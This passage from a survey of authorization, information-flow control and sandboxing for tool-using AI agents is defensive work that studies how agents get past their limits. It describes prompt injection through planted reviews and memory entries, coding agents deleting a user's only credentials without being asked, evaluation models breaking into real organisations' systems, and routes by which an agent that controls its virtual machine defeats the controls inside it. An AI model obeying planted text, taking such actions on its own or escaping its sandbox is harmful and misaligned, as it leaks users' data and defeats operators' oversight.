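Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use two graphs to explain why ordinary permission checks miss these attacks. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it on, from a person to the organisation that runs the agent, then to the agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go.

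If a planted review makes the sales agent email the ledger to a stranger, the delegation graph looks normal because the company gave the agent the email tool and the agent used it. The provenance graph shows arrows from the review to the agent's decision and from the ledger to the outgoing message. A perimeter built from resources and operations contains only the kind of information in the delegation graph.

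Tools appear in both graphs. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which then supplies text from strangers. Surapani and colleagues want the software that authorises a tool call to use both graphs to check whether the agent has authority for the action and whether the content that prompted the action was entitled to prompt it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A trusted directory may supply the address of an approved recipient, but it has no authority to approve sending that person more data. Likewise, permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

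When agents work together, it is easy to lose track of where information came from. A main agent may ask a sub-agent to read an untrusted page and return the facts. Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts this answer more than the original page because it came from inside the system, it also gives more trust to any attacker's text the answer repeats.

Some combinations of resources are harmful even without an attacker or a way to send data out. An assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that no single source reveals. Database researchers have long known that several harmless queries can similarly expose a protected record when combined. Surapani and colleagues found no settled way to limit what an agent may learn by combining sources, and they count this among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

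### Labels that follow the data

FAVA and Tether both use a form of information-flow control, in which labels such as "secret" follow the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system from Microsoft called FIDES, whose labels have two parts. The first is whether the data is trusted, and the second is the set of people who may read it. If an agent combines two items, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read it:

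$$(i_1, S_1) \sqcup (i_2, S_2) = (i_1 \text{ and } i_2 \text{ both trusted},\ S_1 \cap S_2).$$

Suppose Ana asks the sales agent to compare the ledger with the product reviews and email a summary to Ben, who works in finance.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Yes | Everyone |
| Sales ledger | Yes | Ana and Ben |
| Product reviews | No | Everyone |
| All of these combined | No | Ana and Ben |

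Before the agent sends an email, software outside the model checks two rules. The decision to send must depend only on trusted data, and every recipient must be allowed to read the contents. A planted instruction to email the ledger to a stranger breaks both rules, however persuasive it is. The email to Ben also breaks the first rule, because the model had read the reviews when it decided to send it, so simple labelling would block the task along with the attack.

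FIDES avoids this by storing the reviews in a variable that the main model can pass on but doesn't read. Another model, which has no tools, reads the variable and writes the summary into a second variable. The main model then calls the email tool with Ben's address and the name of the second variable. Only Ana's request and the ledger have influenced the address and the decision to send the email, so a policy can allow it even though its text is untrusted. An instruction in a review could still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it couldn't change the recipient.

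Sometimes the agent's next step depends on untrusted text, for example on whether an email contains a meeting request. The second model can then answer with just yes or no. A policy may accept this answer because a single bit leaves an attacker little room for instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks also used to test AgentCap. A basic agent without label checks carried out 152 planted attacks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. However, the checks reduced the number of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

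| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three of the four groups. In the fourth, travel, the checks didn't lower the basic agent's score, because many travel tools may act on untrusted text as long as no confidential data leaves. GPT-4o also had trouble using the variables. Replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised the FIDES travel score from 41% to 68%, so today's much stronger models would probably lose less. But a better model can't remove all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids.

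Stopping every attack also depended on good labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to identify such fields without knowing the attacks. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who could observe which tools the agent called, or how long it took, might still learn something about the secrets it had read.

### Checking the agent's program before it runs

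*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces similar rules before the agent's program runs. The agent writes a short program in the language Scala 3 instead of calling tools one by one. A capability in this program is an ordinary value, such as an open file. Each function has a type that describes what the function accepts and returns, and also records which capabilities it can use. The compiler checks these types and rejects any program that breaks them.

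The program receives secret data in a wrapper. It may apply a function to the wrapped data only if that function uses no capabilities, so the function can't write a file or contact the network.

```scala
contract.map(text => text.length)         // accepted
contract.map(text => report.write(text))  // rejected: uses the file "report"
```

The result of the first line stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the contents, but the agent's model receives only a placeholder. A separate, trusted model can summarise wrapped text, and the summary stays wrapped too. The agent's model therefore never receives the secret, so no instruction can make it reveal the secret.

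Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models on a software project that contained secret files. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. These rates are high because 120 of the trials used planted instructions, which both models usually resisted. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets, sometimes while claiming to be an administrator. Sonnet protected them in 81.8% of these trials and MiniMax in 27.3%.

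Models completed about as many tasks with this method as without it. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed programs than when they called tools in the usual way. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with the method, compared with 43.3% without it. In the customer-service tasks, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs had to be retried, usually once or twice.

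The guarantee weakens when the program starts an outside command, because the compiler can't check what that command does. Protection then depends on a list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. Timing can also leak a little information. When the researchers adapted AgentDojo to their system, one planted attack still succeeded. As with labels, someone also has to decide which files are secret.

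### Actions nobody asked for

Labels and wrappers keep data from going to the wrong place. They don't help if an agent deletes a file its user wanted to keep, because no data leaves and no attacker is involved. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in July and found that none of those on access control dealt with this problem. Rashidi also reports that agents take harmless-looking but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

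That figure comes from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some junk, some project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted the credentials. The agents had permission to delete files in that folder.

The 17.1% result is narrower than the survey's wording suggests, and it isn't a maximum. The researchers ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios, first with a prompt passage stating what the agent was authorised to do and then without it.

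| Model running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the passage | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the full set of 500 scenarios. But the larger set also varied other features of the task, and the passage made a difference of only 2.6 points there for GLM-4.6. Stating the limits in the prompt may therefore help much less than the first result suggests.

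The harness mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before it continues. This caution didn't seem to reduce task completion much. OpenHands completed 74.8% of its tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

These rates don't show how often agents overstep in everyday use, because Qu and colleagues built every scenario around a temptation. The smaller set also gave unstable results. MiniMax's rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when they repeated the test with a different random seed. In a hand check of 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. Still, a perimeter would have prevented few of the genuine cases because, as Rashidi points out, the agents already had the access they misused.

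### Systems that trust the agent's output

An agent can do harm outside its perimeter through other software, such as the build service that held a production key. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, which sells agent security, argues in an SC Media column that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. The company's researchers presented seven cases in which a restricted coding agent got past its intended boundary through trusted software outside the sandbox.

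This boundary should also include the agent's later sessions. Surapani and colleagues warn that in those sessions the agent may treat an instruction a stranger planted in its memory as established background.

Karliner gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read the records and propose corrections, but issuing a payment or changing a supplier's bank details should require separate authorisation. This division fails if the accounting system applies proposed corrections automatically, because the agent can then in effect change the bank details itself.

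### Writing flow rules into the perimeter

Supporters of perimeters have a good reply to much of this. The cases show that pairs of resources and operations are too coarse, but a perimeter can contain more detailed entries. One entry for the sales agent might be

$$(\text{email},\ \text{send},\ \text{to Ben},\ \text{only data that Ben may read}).$$

The claim is still that no run leaves $P$, but $P$ now excludes sending the ledger to a stranger. Anthropic's fix to Cowork was a small step in this direction because it narrowed "contact this service" to "contact this service as this session". Cloudflare's one-way narrowing is blunter and can remove the outward channel once the agent has read protected data.

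*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a research system from Tsinghua University, enforces both kinds of rule at the same boundary. An outgoing action must pass an operation check, which covers the agent's capabilities, the limits of its task and its budget. It must also pass a flow check, which compares the labels on the data with a register of recipients that the agent can't edit. A person can sometimes release sensitive data that fails the flow check, but each release covers one exact message to one recipient and doesn't make untrusted data trusted. In the developer's own tests on 33 tasks, there were no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

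Flow rules become more restrictive as an agent works, because each new source can only shrink the set of permitted readers or lower the trust level. An agent that runs for long enough may be unable to send anything to anyone. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this effect, known as label creep, in a simulator. The number of agents and the way they shared tools strongly affected how much useful work was lost, but no arrangement prevented the loss entirely. Somebody therefore has to decide when to remove a label from data, and a wrong decision can leak a secret.

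Software can remove some of the unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of them in tests with a small open model, and it kept the labels needed to detect almost all the attacks. But it missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. With such a tool, part of the guarantee becomes an error rate again, which someone would have to measure for each new model.

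Detailed rules also enlarge the trusted computing base. In *APPA* (2026), another system of this kind, the trusted base includes the rule-checking engine, the settings for each deployment, the description of every tool and any program that cleans data before release. If a description omits one way a tool sends data out, the checks will approve a leak. Rashidi found that all the enforcement systems in the survey depend on a correct policy, and that none of the papers measured how often policy writers make mistakes. The rule that let files leave Cowork was such a mistake, and the company that made it has far more security expertise than most of its customers.

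Some harms remain even if every rule is correct. Zhang acknowledges that a trusted recipient can forward what it receives, that untrusted text can still change the agent's plans, and that some effects can't be undone. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to count the unauthorised effects a system leaves possible, as well as those the agent causes.

Unrequested actions are the hardest to rule out in advance. A perimeter for fixing a bug can forbid deleting files, but an agent asked to tidy a folder needs to be able to delete some. The company could protect known credential files, or keep a copy of everything the agent deletes so that the user can restore it, but the agent would still have to work out which files the user wanted to keep.

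## Whether declared limits match what agents can do

The parser manifest forbids the agent to read the developer's home folder. That rule doesn't protect the folder if the developer forgot to turn the sandbox on, or if the agent's file editor runs outside it. The manifest itself could also be wrong if its author allowed access to a folder that the company never meant to share.

Let $I$ be the set of operations the organisation intended to allow, $P$ the perimeter that someone wrote down, and $R$ what the running agent can actually do. The dangerous operations are those in $R$ but not in $I$, and each of them comes from one of two sources:

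$$R \setminus I \ \subseteq\ (R \setminus P) \cup (P \setminus I).$$

Faulty enforcement or setup produces $R \setminus P$, and a mistake by the policy's author produces $P \setminus I$. The opposite mismatch, where the agent can't do something it needs to do, is easier to notice.

### Measuring outcomes instead of settings

A reach calculation based on permission records repeats any error in those records. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what three coding agents could do under 13 combinations of settings. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode. The researchers read the source code of specific versions and ran experiments in controlled environments with synthetic data and credentials.

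The study began with a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. The list also covers networks, user accounts, software releases, databases and business records. Each entry specifies the starting conditions and what counts as completion. For example, deploying software counts only if the running application changes, and replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. Because each entry describes a result rather than a tool, the same list works for products with different tools.

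For each outcome, the researchers looked for the smallest groups of principals that could bring it about, meaning groups in which every member was needed. A principal is a person or program to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. Here the principals were the user, the assistant that carries out the work, any other agents it starts and, in some modes, a second model that reviews its requests.

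The paper illustrates this with a bank. If a case handler can pay compensation directly, the smallest group is the case handler alone. If a payment reviewer has to approve each payment, the smallest group contains both people. If nobody has access to payments, no group can bring about the outcome.

Two measures then describe a configuration $C$. Let $X$ be the whole list, $X_C$ the outcomes that some group can bring about, and $m_C(x)$ the size of the smallest group for outcome $x$:

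$$v_C = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|} \qquad\qquad \bar m_C = \frac{1}{|X_C|} \sum_{x \in X_C} m_C(x).$$

The share of outcomes within reach, $v_C$, is called system authority. The average number of participants required, $\bar m_C$, is called authority separation.

In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the assistant could bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. Two outcomes, changing a password and activating a group membership, were out of reach. The profile is therefore

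$$v = \frac{597}{599} = 0.997 \qquad\qquad \bar m = \frac{318 \times 1 + 279 \times 2}{597} = 1.467.$$

### What the 13 configurations allowed

Two pairs of configurations had identical profiles, so the results fit in 11 rows.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Needing one principal | Needing two | Needing three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
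| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
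| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Full Access made only two more outcomes possible for Codex than the approval modes did, although its name suggests a larger difference. But the share of outcomes that Codex could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. An administrator would therefore be wrong to think of an approval mode as a smaller perimeter, because almost everything on the list remains possible if the reviewer agrees.

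OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor, but it allowed the same 537 outcomes as Build mode, and a single principal could bring about all of them. Plan mode keeps the shell, which OpenCode doesn't sandbox. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduced the outcomes from 552 to 76. Someone who switched between the two products and relied on the name "Plan" would get a very different limit.

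### Removing a route and adding a reviewer

A control makes an outcome impossible only if it closes every route to that outcome. OpenCode's Plan mode closes one of several routes, so the number of outcomes the agent can reach stays the same. Gemini's Plan mode closes a route that most of the outcomes depended on. Because so many outcomes depend on the shell, the number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can reach.

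An agent can still reach the same outcomes when a reviewer is added, but they depend on another decision. Gemini's optional model review didn't change the total in any mode. It raised the average in Default mode from 1.857 to 2.837 because nearly every route passed through the reviewing model. Only 11 outcomes finished before the review.

If Gemini's Plan mode has closed every route to an outcome, the assistant can't bring it about, whatever the model writes. When a control relies on a reviewer, its strength depends on how well the reviewer judges each request. The average doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts every reviewer as one full participant, however careless. Gemini's Yolo mode with model review scores 1.993, compared with 1.857 for Default mode with a human user. The higher score doesn't show that Yolo mode is safer, because text that misleads the assistant might mislead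 the reviewing model too. Human approval isn't much of a guarantee either, since people accept most permission prompts, as Chen and colleagues point out.

The researchers also found gaps in Codex's and OpenCode's rules for reviewing individual requests, and reported them privately to the developers in September. The gaps were less serious in Codex because its sandbox still protected files outside the project unless a reviewer agreed. OpenCode had no sandbox, so the assistant could act without the user's approval.

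Adding agents to a system does not necessarily add checks on what it does. The agents that Codex's assistant starts have the same reach as the assistant, so each is another principal that can act alone. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, could bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. A reviewer can also add to the system's reach. Although the model that reviews requests in Codex's automatic approval mode runs under a profile configured as read-only, it could bring about 134 outcomes without the assistant. Most were reads, but 27 changed something, such as the state of a terminal.

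### What a list of 599 outcomes leaves out

Codex Full Access achieved every outcome on the list, so the list can't show that mode's limits. The researchers also supplied the accounts, credentials, software and connections that each outcome required, so the total doesn't measure what Codex could do on an ordinary laptop. A company could prevent many of these outcomes by withholding the credentials. The study therefore compares the products' own controls rather than the restrictions that customers add.

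The measures give every outcome equal weight, whether it is reading one file or deploying an application, and they show what is possible rather than what is likely. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed routes. If so, an outcome they counted as impossible could be possible, or one they thought needed approval might not need it. Either error would make a product look safer than it is. The results apply to product versions from August 2026, and an update could change them.

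For an auditor, the method is more useful than the totals. A company could list a few dozen outcomes that would seriously harm it, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, and find the smallest group in its own deployment that could cause each one.

### Declarations that limit nothing

Some declarations look like limits but don't enforce anything. For example, a skill can list tools in a field called "allowed-tools". *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Claude Code this field only approves the listed tools in advance, and the agent can still use its other tools under the usual rules.

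*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) contrasts agent skills with browser extensions. Browsers enforce an extension's list of permissions, and researchers found that developers usually asked for more than they needed. A skill's list restricts nothing, so the skill can reach far more than it declares. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) compares what a skill declares, $D$, with what its code and instructions can do, $A$. The set $D \setminus A$ is unnecessary access, and $A \setminus D$ is undeclared access. The comparison measures these mismatches but doesn't determine whether a skill is safe, and it depends on analysers that recognise only certain patterns in code.

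Many projects declare no limits. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 0.5% of agent configuration files (31 of 6,145), compared with 33% of the files that define automated build and release jobs. The comparison is a little unfair because the agent files include plain instructions, which nobody would expect to contain permissions. But if a project declares no limits, an auditor has nothing to compare with the agent's actual access.

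Enforced rules can also leave gaps between them. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examined one vendor's permission rules and sandbox, which cover different operations. On some routes to a protected file, neither mechanism checks access. That violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, even if both mechanisms work as documented.

A setup mistake can also leave a real limit missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that a misconfiguration left evaluations connected to the internet when both the company and its testing partner believed they were offline. In six of the roughly 141,000 runs Anthropic reviewed, models told in their prompts that they had no internet access broke into the real systems of three organisations.

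In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommended that evaluators verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. The company admitted that it had largely relied on the configuration, with no second layer of defence. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that the model has no access, which may be false.

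Checking what an agent can reach before it runs is better than searching the records later, because a search can miss runs. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and that these included a fourth incident.

### Mistakes by the policy's author

A sandbox that enforces its policy perfectly also enforces any mistakes in it, and none of the enforcement mechanisms in Rashidi's July survey addresses this problem. A policy's author may write contradictory rules, or grant broad access because working out a narrower grant takes too long. Rashidi thinks such mistakes may be at least as great a risk to systems as weak enforcement.

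The main evidence for this view is a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers published on GitHub. Depending on the type of evasion, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps. These gaps are a strong argument against listing what is forbidden, but they don't show how often developers make mistakes when they list what is allowed. Rashidi also doesn't claim that the survey's search was exhaustive.

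A single mistake can do a lot of damage. *Reparo* (2026), which describes a system for writing and checking access policies, reports that Microsoft researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data in 2023. They meant to share one dataset, but the token in their download link gave full control of an entire storage account.

Language models make similar errors when they write policies. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model whose policy should let developers read the folder "project-data" but instead allows everything whose name begins with "project-". In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote policies directly left out the necessary condition in 60% of the policies that depended on who owned a resource. Models also turned permission for a patient's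 assigned nurse into permission for every nurse. A policy with such an error still compiles, so a syntax check won't catch it.

A typing mistake can remove a limit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a list of forbidden tool servers blocks nothing if the whole list is invalid, whereas an invalid list of permitted servers blocks everything. Claude Code also starts sessions without an organisation's central settings file if the developer's account can't read it. An administrator who restricts access to the file too tightly may deploy no policy, and will see this only in a status report.

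Users who write their own rules may avoid the difficult decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Some approved each action, some left the decisions to a model, and others wrote one standing rule for each of four kinds of consequence. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the risky decisions until the agent was working. Among the rule writers, 148 actions that exceeded the user's request went ahead. People had approved 133 of them, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

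### Testing what should fail

The most direct way to find a mismatch between $P$ and $R$ is to attempt operations that the perimeter forbids. A short set of tests for the parser task might look like this.

| Attempt from inside the agent's environment | Required result |
|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Succeeds |
| Read a harmless test file in the home folder | Fails |
| Edit the agent's own settings | Fails |
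| Contact the package site | Succeeds |
| Contact a site that isn't on the list | Fails |
| Push to the branch for this task | Succeeds |
| Push to a test project's branch | Fails |

Attempts that should succeed are as important as those that should fail, because if the network were down, every forbidden connection would fail and the perimeter would seem to work. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) therefore pairs the two kinds of test, for example by trying one website that the rules allow and one that they don't.

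When a test asks the agent to attempt a forbidden operation, a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have declined before the sandbox could block it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by submitting the same requests with and without the sandbox layer. In 88 valid pairs of runs, 45 requests failed with the layer and succeeded without it, and none did the opposite. The remaining 43 gave the same result both times, so they were no evidence that the layer worked. Anyone who repeats this comparison needs a disposable environment, since some of the forbidden operations will succeed.

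A script that attempts the forbidden actions directly works even if the model would refuse to try them, provided it runs under the agent's account and inside the same sandbox. It should also try to produce each forbidden result with every tool the agent has. A test of OpenCode's Plan mode that tried only the file editor would have passed, even though the shell could still change files.

Davidovich and colleagues ran checks of this kind before every trial in their study of restricted coding agents. If a restriction wasn't active, they discarded the attempt and started again. An organisation could do the same before each task to catch a disabled sandbox or a network filter that hadn't loaded.

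*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with one deployed agent and inspecting the access of its running process, rather than trusting the architecture diagram. For each action, the auditor records which account enforces the limit, what the action can affect and what they observed when they tried it. Any discrepancy becomes a permanent test, so the same fault can't return unnoticed.

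Tests can find holes in a perimeter, but passing them all doesn't prove that it has none. The tests in the table try only one unlisted website out of millions, and they don't cover routes that nobody thought of. Anthropic therefore asks its evaluation partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. The model may find routes that a person would miss. If it finds none, a stronger model may still find one later.

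### Reviewing changes to the configuration

A reviewer can examine a change to the declared limits before the agent runs with it. The new entries, $P_{\text{new}} \setminus P_{\text{old}}$, matter most, and each should have a reason. The reviewer could catch a developer approving a whole domain to fix one failing job, or adding an email tool to an agent that already reads private records and public reviews. The reviewer can also consider rare operations that would be too dangerous or expensive to test.

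Kapner and colleagues scanned the files in 3,171 public repositories, of which 2,660 contained an assembled agent setup. From the files alone, they found that 409 of these setups, or 15.4%, had either broad advance approval to run programs or a tool server with no fixed version. Without a fixed version, the same configuration may run different code after an update. The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tools, so the percentage may not apply to private companies.

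The researchers measured whether a setting appears in a file and consulted the product's documentation for its meaning. They treat its use in a real deployment as a separate fact, which they did not measure. A broad grant in a repository may be harmless if the sandbox blocks whatever it would allow, and a narrow grant may fail to limit the agent if the product ignores it.

Their own error shows how easily a reviewer can misread a setting. The scanner classed one kind of grant as permission to run any program, and a separately written audit script did the same. Claude Code's documentation showed that both were wrong, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. This error caused false alarms, but two checks could just as easily both class a dangerous setting as safe.

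A review that starts only when someone edits a configuration file will miss changes elsewhere. A new version of the product may interpret the same setting differently, and an approved website may add file uploads. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* found that 74% of agent configuration files had at most two recorded versions, partly because most were only a few months old. An organisation should therefore repeat the tests after updates to the harness, the tools or the sandbox, even if nobody has edited the policy.

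Neither method will reveal $P \setminus I$ if it checks access only against the policy. Suppose the parser manifest's author mistakenly allows the agent to read a folder of customer data. A test generated from the manifest will confirm that the agent can read the folder, and a later review will find no change. *Reparo* describes the same problem with automated checks. A policy and tests that come from the same evidence may share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove that the policy is correct. Someone who knows what the data is for, and preferably didn't write the manifest, has to decide which accesses should fail.

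## What the limits assume about the layers beneath them

Even if a manifest has no mistakes and passes every test, a flaw in the operating system may still let the agent read the developer's home folder. No run of the agent leaves $P$ if the assumptions $A$ hold, but most of those assumptions concern software and hardware that the manifest's author didn't build.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind its proposed operating system for agents: the hardware keeps programs' memory separate, a small trusted kernel works correctly, the cryptography is unbroken, and the policies come from a trusted source. Any product that limits an agent depends on similar assumptions, whether or not its vendor publishes them.

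An auditor can find out how much depends on one assumption by treating it as false and recalculating the agent's reach. Let $B_i$ be everything on the far side of layer $i$, including any keys there. If that layer fails, the agent's direct grants grow from $G$ to $G \cup B_i$, and the auditor continues the calculation from the larger set. In the parser task, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the real git token. If the proxy runs on the developer's laptop, an agent that escapes the sandbox may be able to take the token. If the proxy runs on a separate server, the escaped agent can still only ask it to push to one branch.

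### Operating-system sandboxes and containers

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands on the user's own machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses any request that the sandbox's rules forbid. OpenAI explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox* that it chose this method because many developers have customised their laptops in ways that take work to reproduce in a container.

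The trusted computing base here includes the host's whole kernel, the sandbox's rules and the part of the harness that starts each command inside the sandbox. A perimeter depends on the kernel applying the rules to every process the agent starts, and on no program outside the sandbox running what the agent leaves behind. The second condition is harder to guarantee. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could alter code in the project folder and that the user's editor could later run it without a sandbox.

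If the harness starts a command without the sandbox, the agent can do anything the user's account can do. If the kernel has a serious flaw, the agent may gain access to the whole machine, including other users' files. Tests that attempt forbidden operations can detect a missing sandbox, but they can't rule out an unknown kernel flaw. For that, the organisation has to install updates promptly and rely on the scrutiny that a widely used kernel receives.

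A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. But containers on one machine share its kernel, so a flaw there could expose the machine itself, as The Stack, a technology news site, explains. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, reduces this risk by intercepting many of the container's requests before they reach the host's kernel. An attacker might then have to break gVisor and then the host's kernel. Security still depends on the host's kernel, but the agent has less direct contact with it.

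If a container fails to confine an agent, what else the agent can reach depends on where the container runs. Anthropic uses gVisor for code execution in claude.ai, on servers that many customers share, so its engineers concentrated on protecting the company's infrastructure and keeping customers apart. A failure there could expose other people's sessions, whereas a failure on a laptop would expose the user's own files. A team can test the separation by trying to reach one of its own sessions from another, and published research on gVisor may reveal flaws that the test would miss.

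### Virtual machines and Cowork's outer controls

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel. An agent that takes full control of this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, because a program on the host, the hypervisor, limits which memory and devices the guest can use. The trusted computing base for this boundary is the hypervisor, the virtual devices it provides and the processor features that separate one machine's memory from another's. If any of these fails, the agent may reach the host's files and credentials and any other virtual machines on the same host.

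However, some controls on an agent may run inside the guest, and an agent that fully controls the guest kernel can defeat them. Anthropic reports that two of Claude Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent gained full administrative control of its virtual machine. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic keeps minimal because it relies mostly on the two outside.

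Let $P_{\text{inner}}$ be the operations that the guest's own controls allow, and $P_{\text{outer}}$ those that the outer controls allow. An operation normally has to satisfy both, but after a takeover only the outer controls count:

$$P_{\text{normal}} = P_{\text{inner}} \cap P_{\text{outer}} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{takeover}} = P_{\text{outer}}.$$

An organisation that expects the perimeter to survive a takeover should therefore judge it by $P_{\text{outer}}$ alone. Cowork does well on credentials, because it keeps the user's own credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine only a limited token for the session. The shared folder remains exposed, and Anthropic accepts that a compromised Claude could damage whatever the user has put there.

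Anthropic added a proxy after files left through its own service. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an agent that controlled the guest kernel could probably interfere with it. If the only filter outside the machine checked domain names, files could then leave the same way again.

To find out which controls would survive a compromise of the guest, a team can give a tester administrator rights inside it and have the tester repeat the forbidden operations. If an operation failed before and succeeds now, only controls inside the guest were blocking it.

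### Airlock: policy and credentials in a second machine

Someone who controls the host of an ordinary virtual machine can usually read the guest's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) hide that memory from the host. The trusted computing base for keeping the memory secret therefore excludes the host's kernel and hypervisor, but still includes the processor, the firmware and the software inside the machine. Running an agent and the software that enforces its limits in a single confidential machine does little to protect those limits, because an agent that takes over the machine's kernel also takes over the enforcement software.

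*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses two confidential machines instead. One runs the agent and its tools, while the other, called the Airlock machine, holds the network and file policies, the real credentials and the logs.

The agent's machine can reach a network or disk only through two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both. When the agent tries to open a connection, software in the Airlock machine checks the request against the policy. If the policy allows it, the software opens the connection itself and passes the data along. As in Microsoft's redesign of Azure SRE Agent, the agent holds only placeholders for credentials, and the Airlock machine substitutes the real ones in approved requests.

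Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent fully controls its own machine's kernel and that the host may be helping it. They trust the processor, the firmware (including their additions to it), everything in the Airlock machine, and the user's choice of policy. They exclude physical attacks, denial of service, and the misuse of approved services, so an agent allowed to upload files to a service could still upload the wrong ones.

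Under these assumptions, the researchers argue, an agent that has taken over its own machine still can't change the policy, read the real credentials or alter the logs. They also consider what would remain if the protection failed:

- If the agent reached the network without going through the Airlock machine, it would still have none of the user's credentials.
- If the agent took over the Airlock machine, the policy and credentials would have no protection, but nobody could rewrite the earlier log records, because copies are in an append-only ledger elsewhere. Some records from the last few seconds could be missing, although new encrypted web connections have to wait until the ledger has recorded them.

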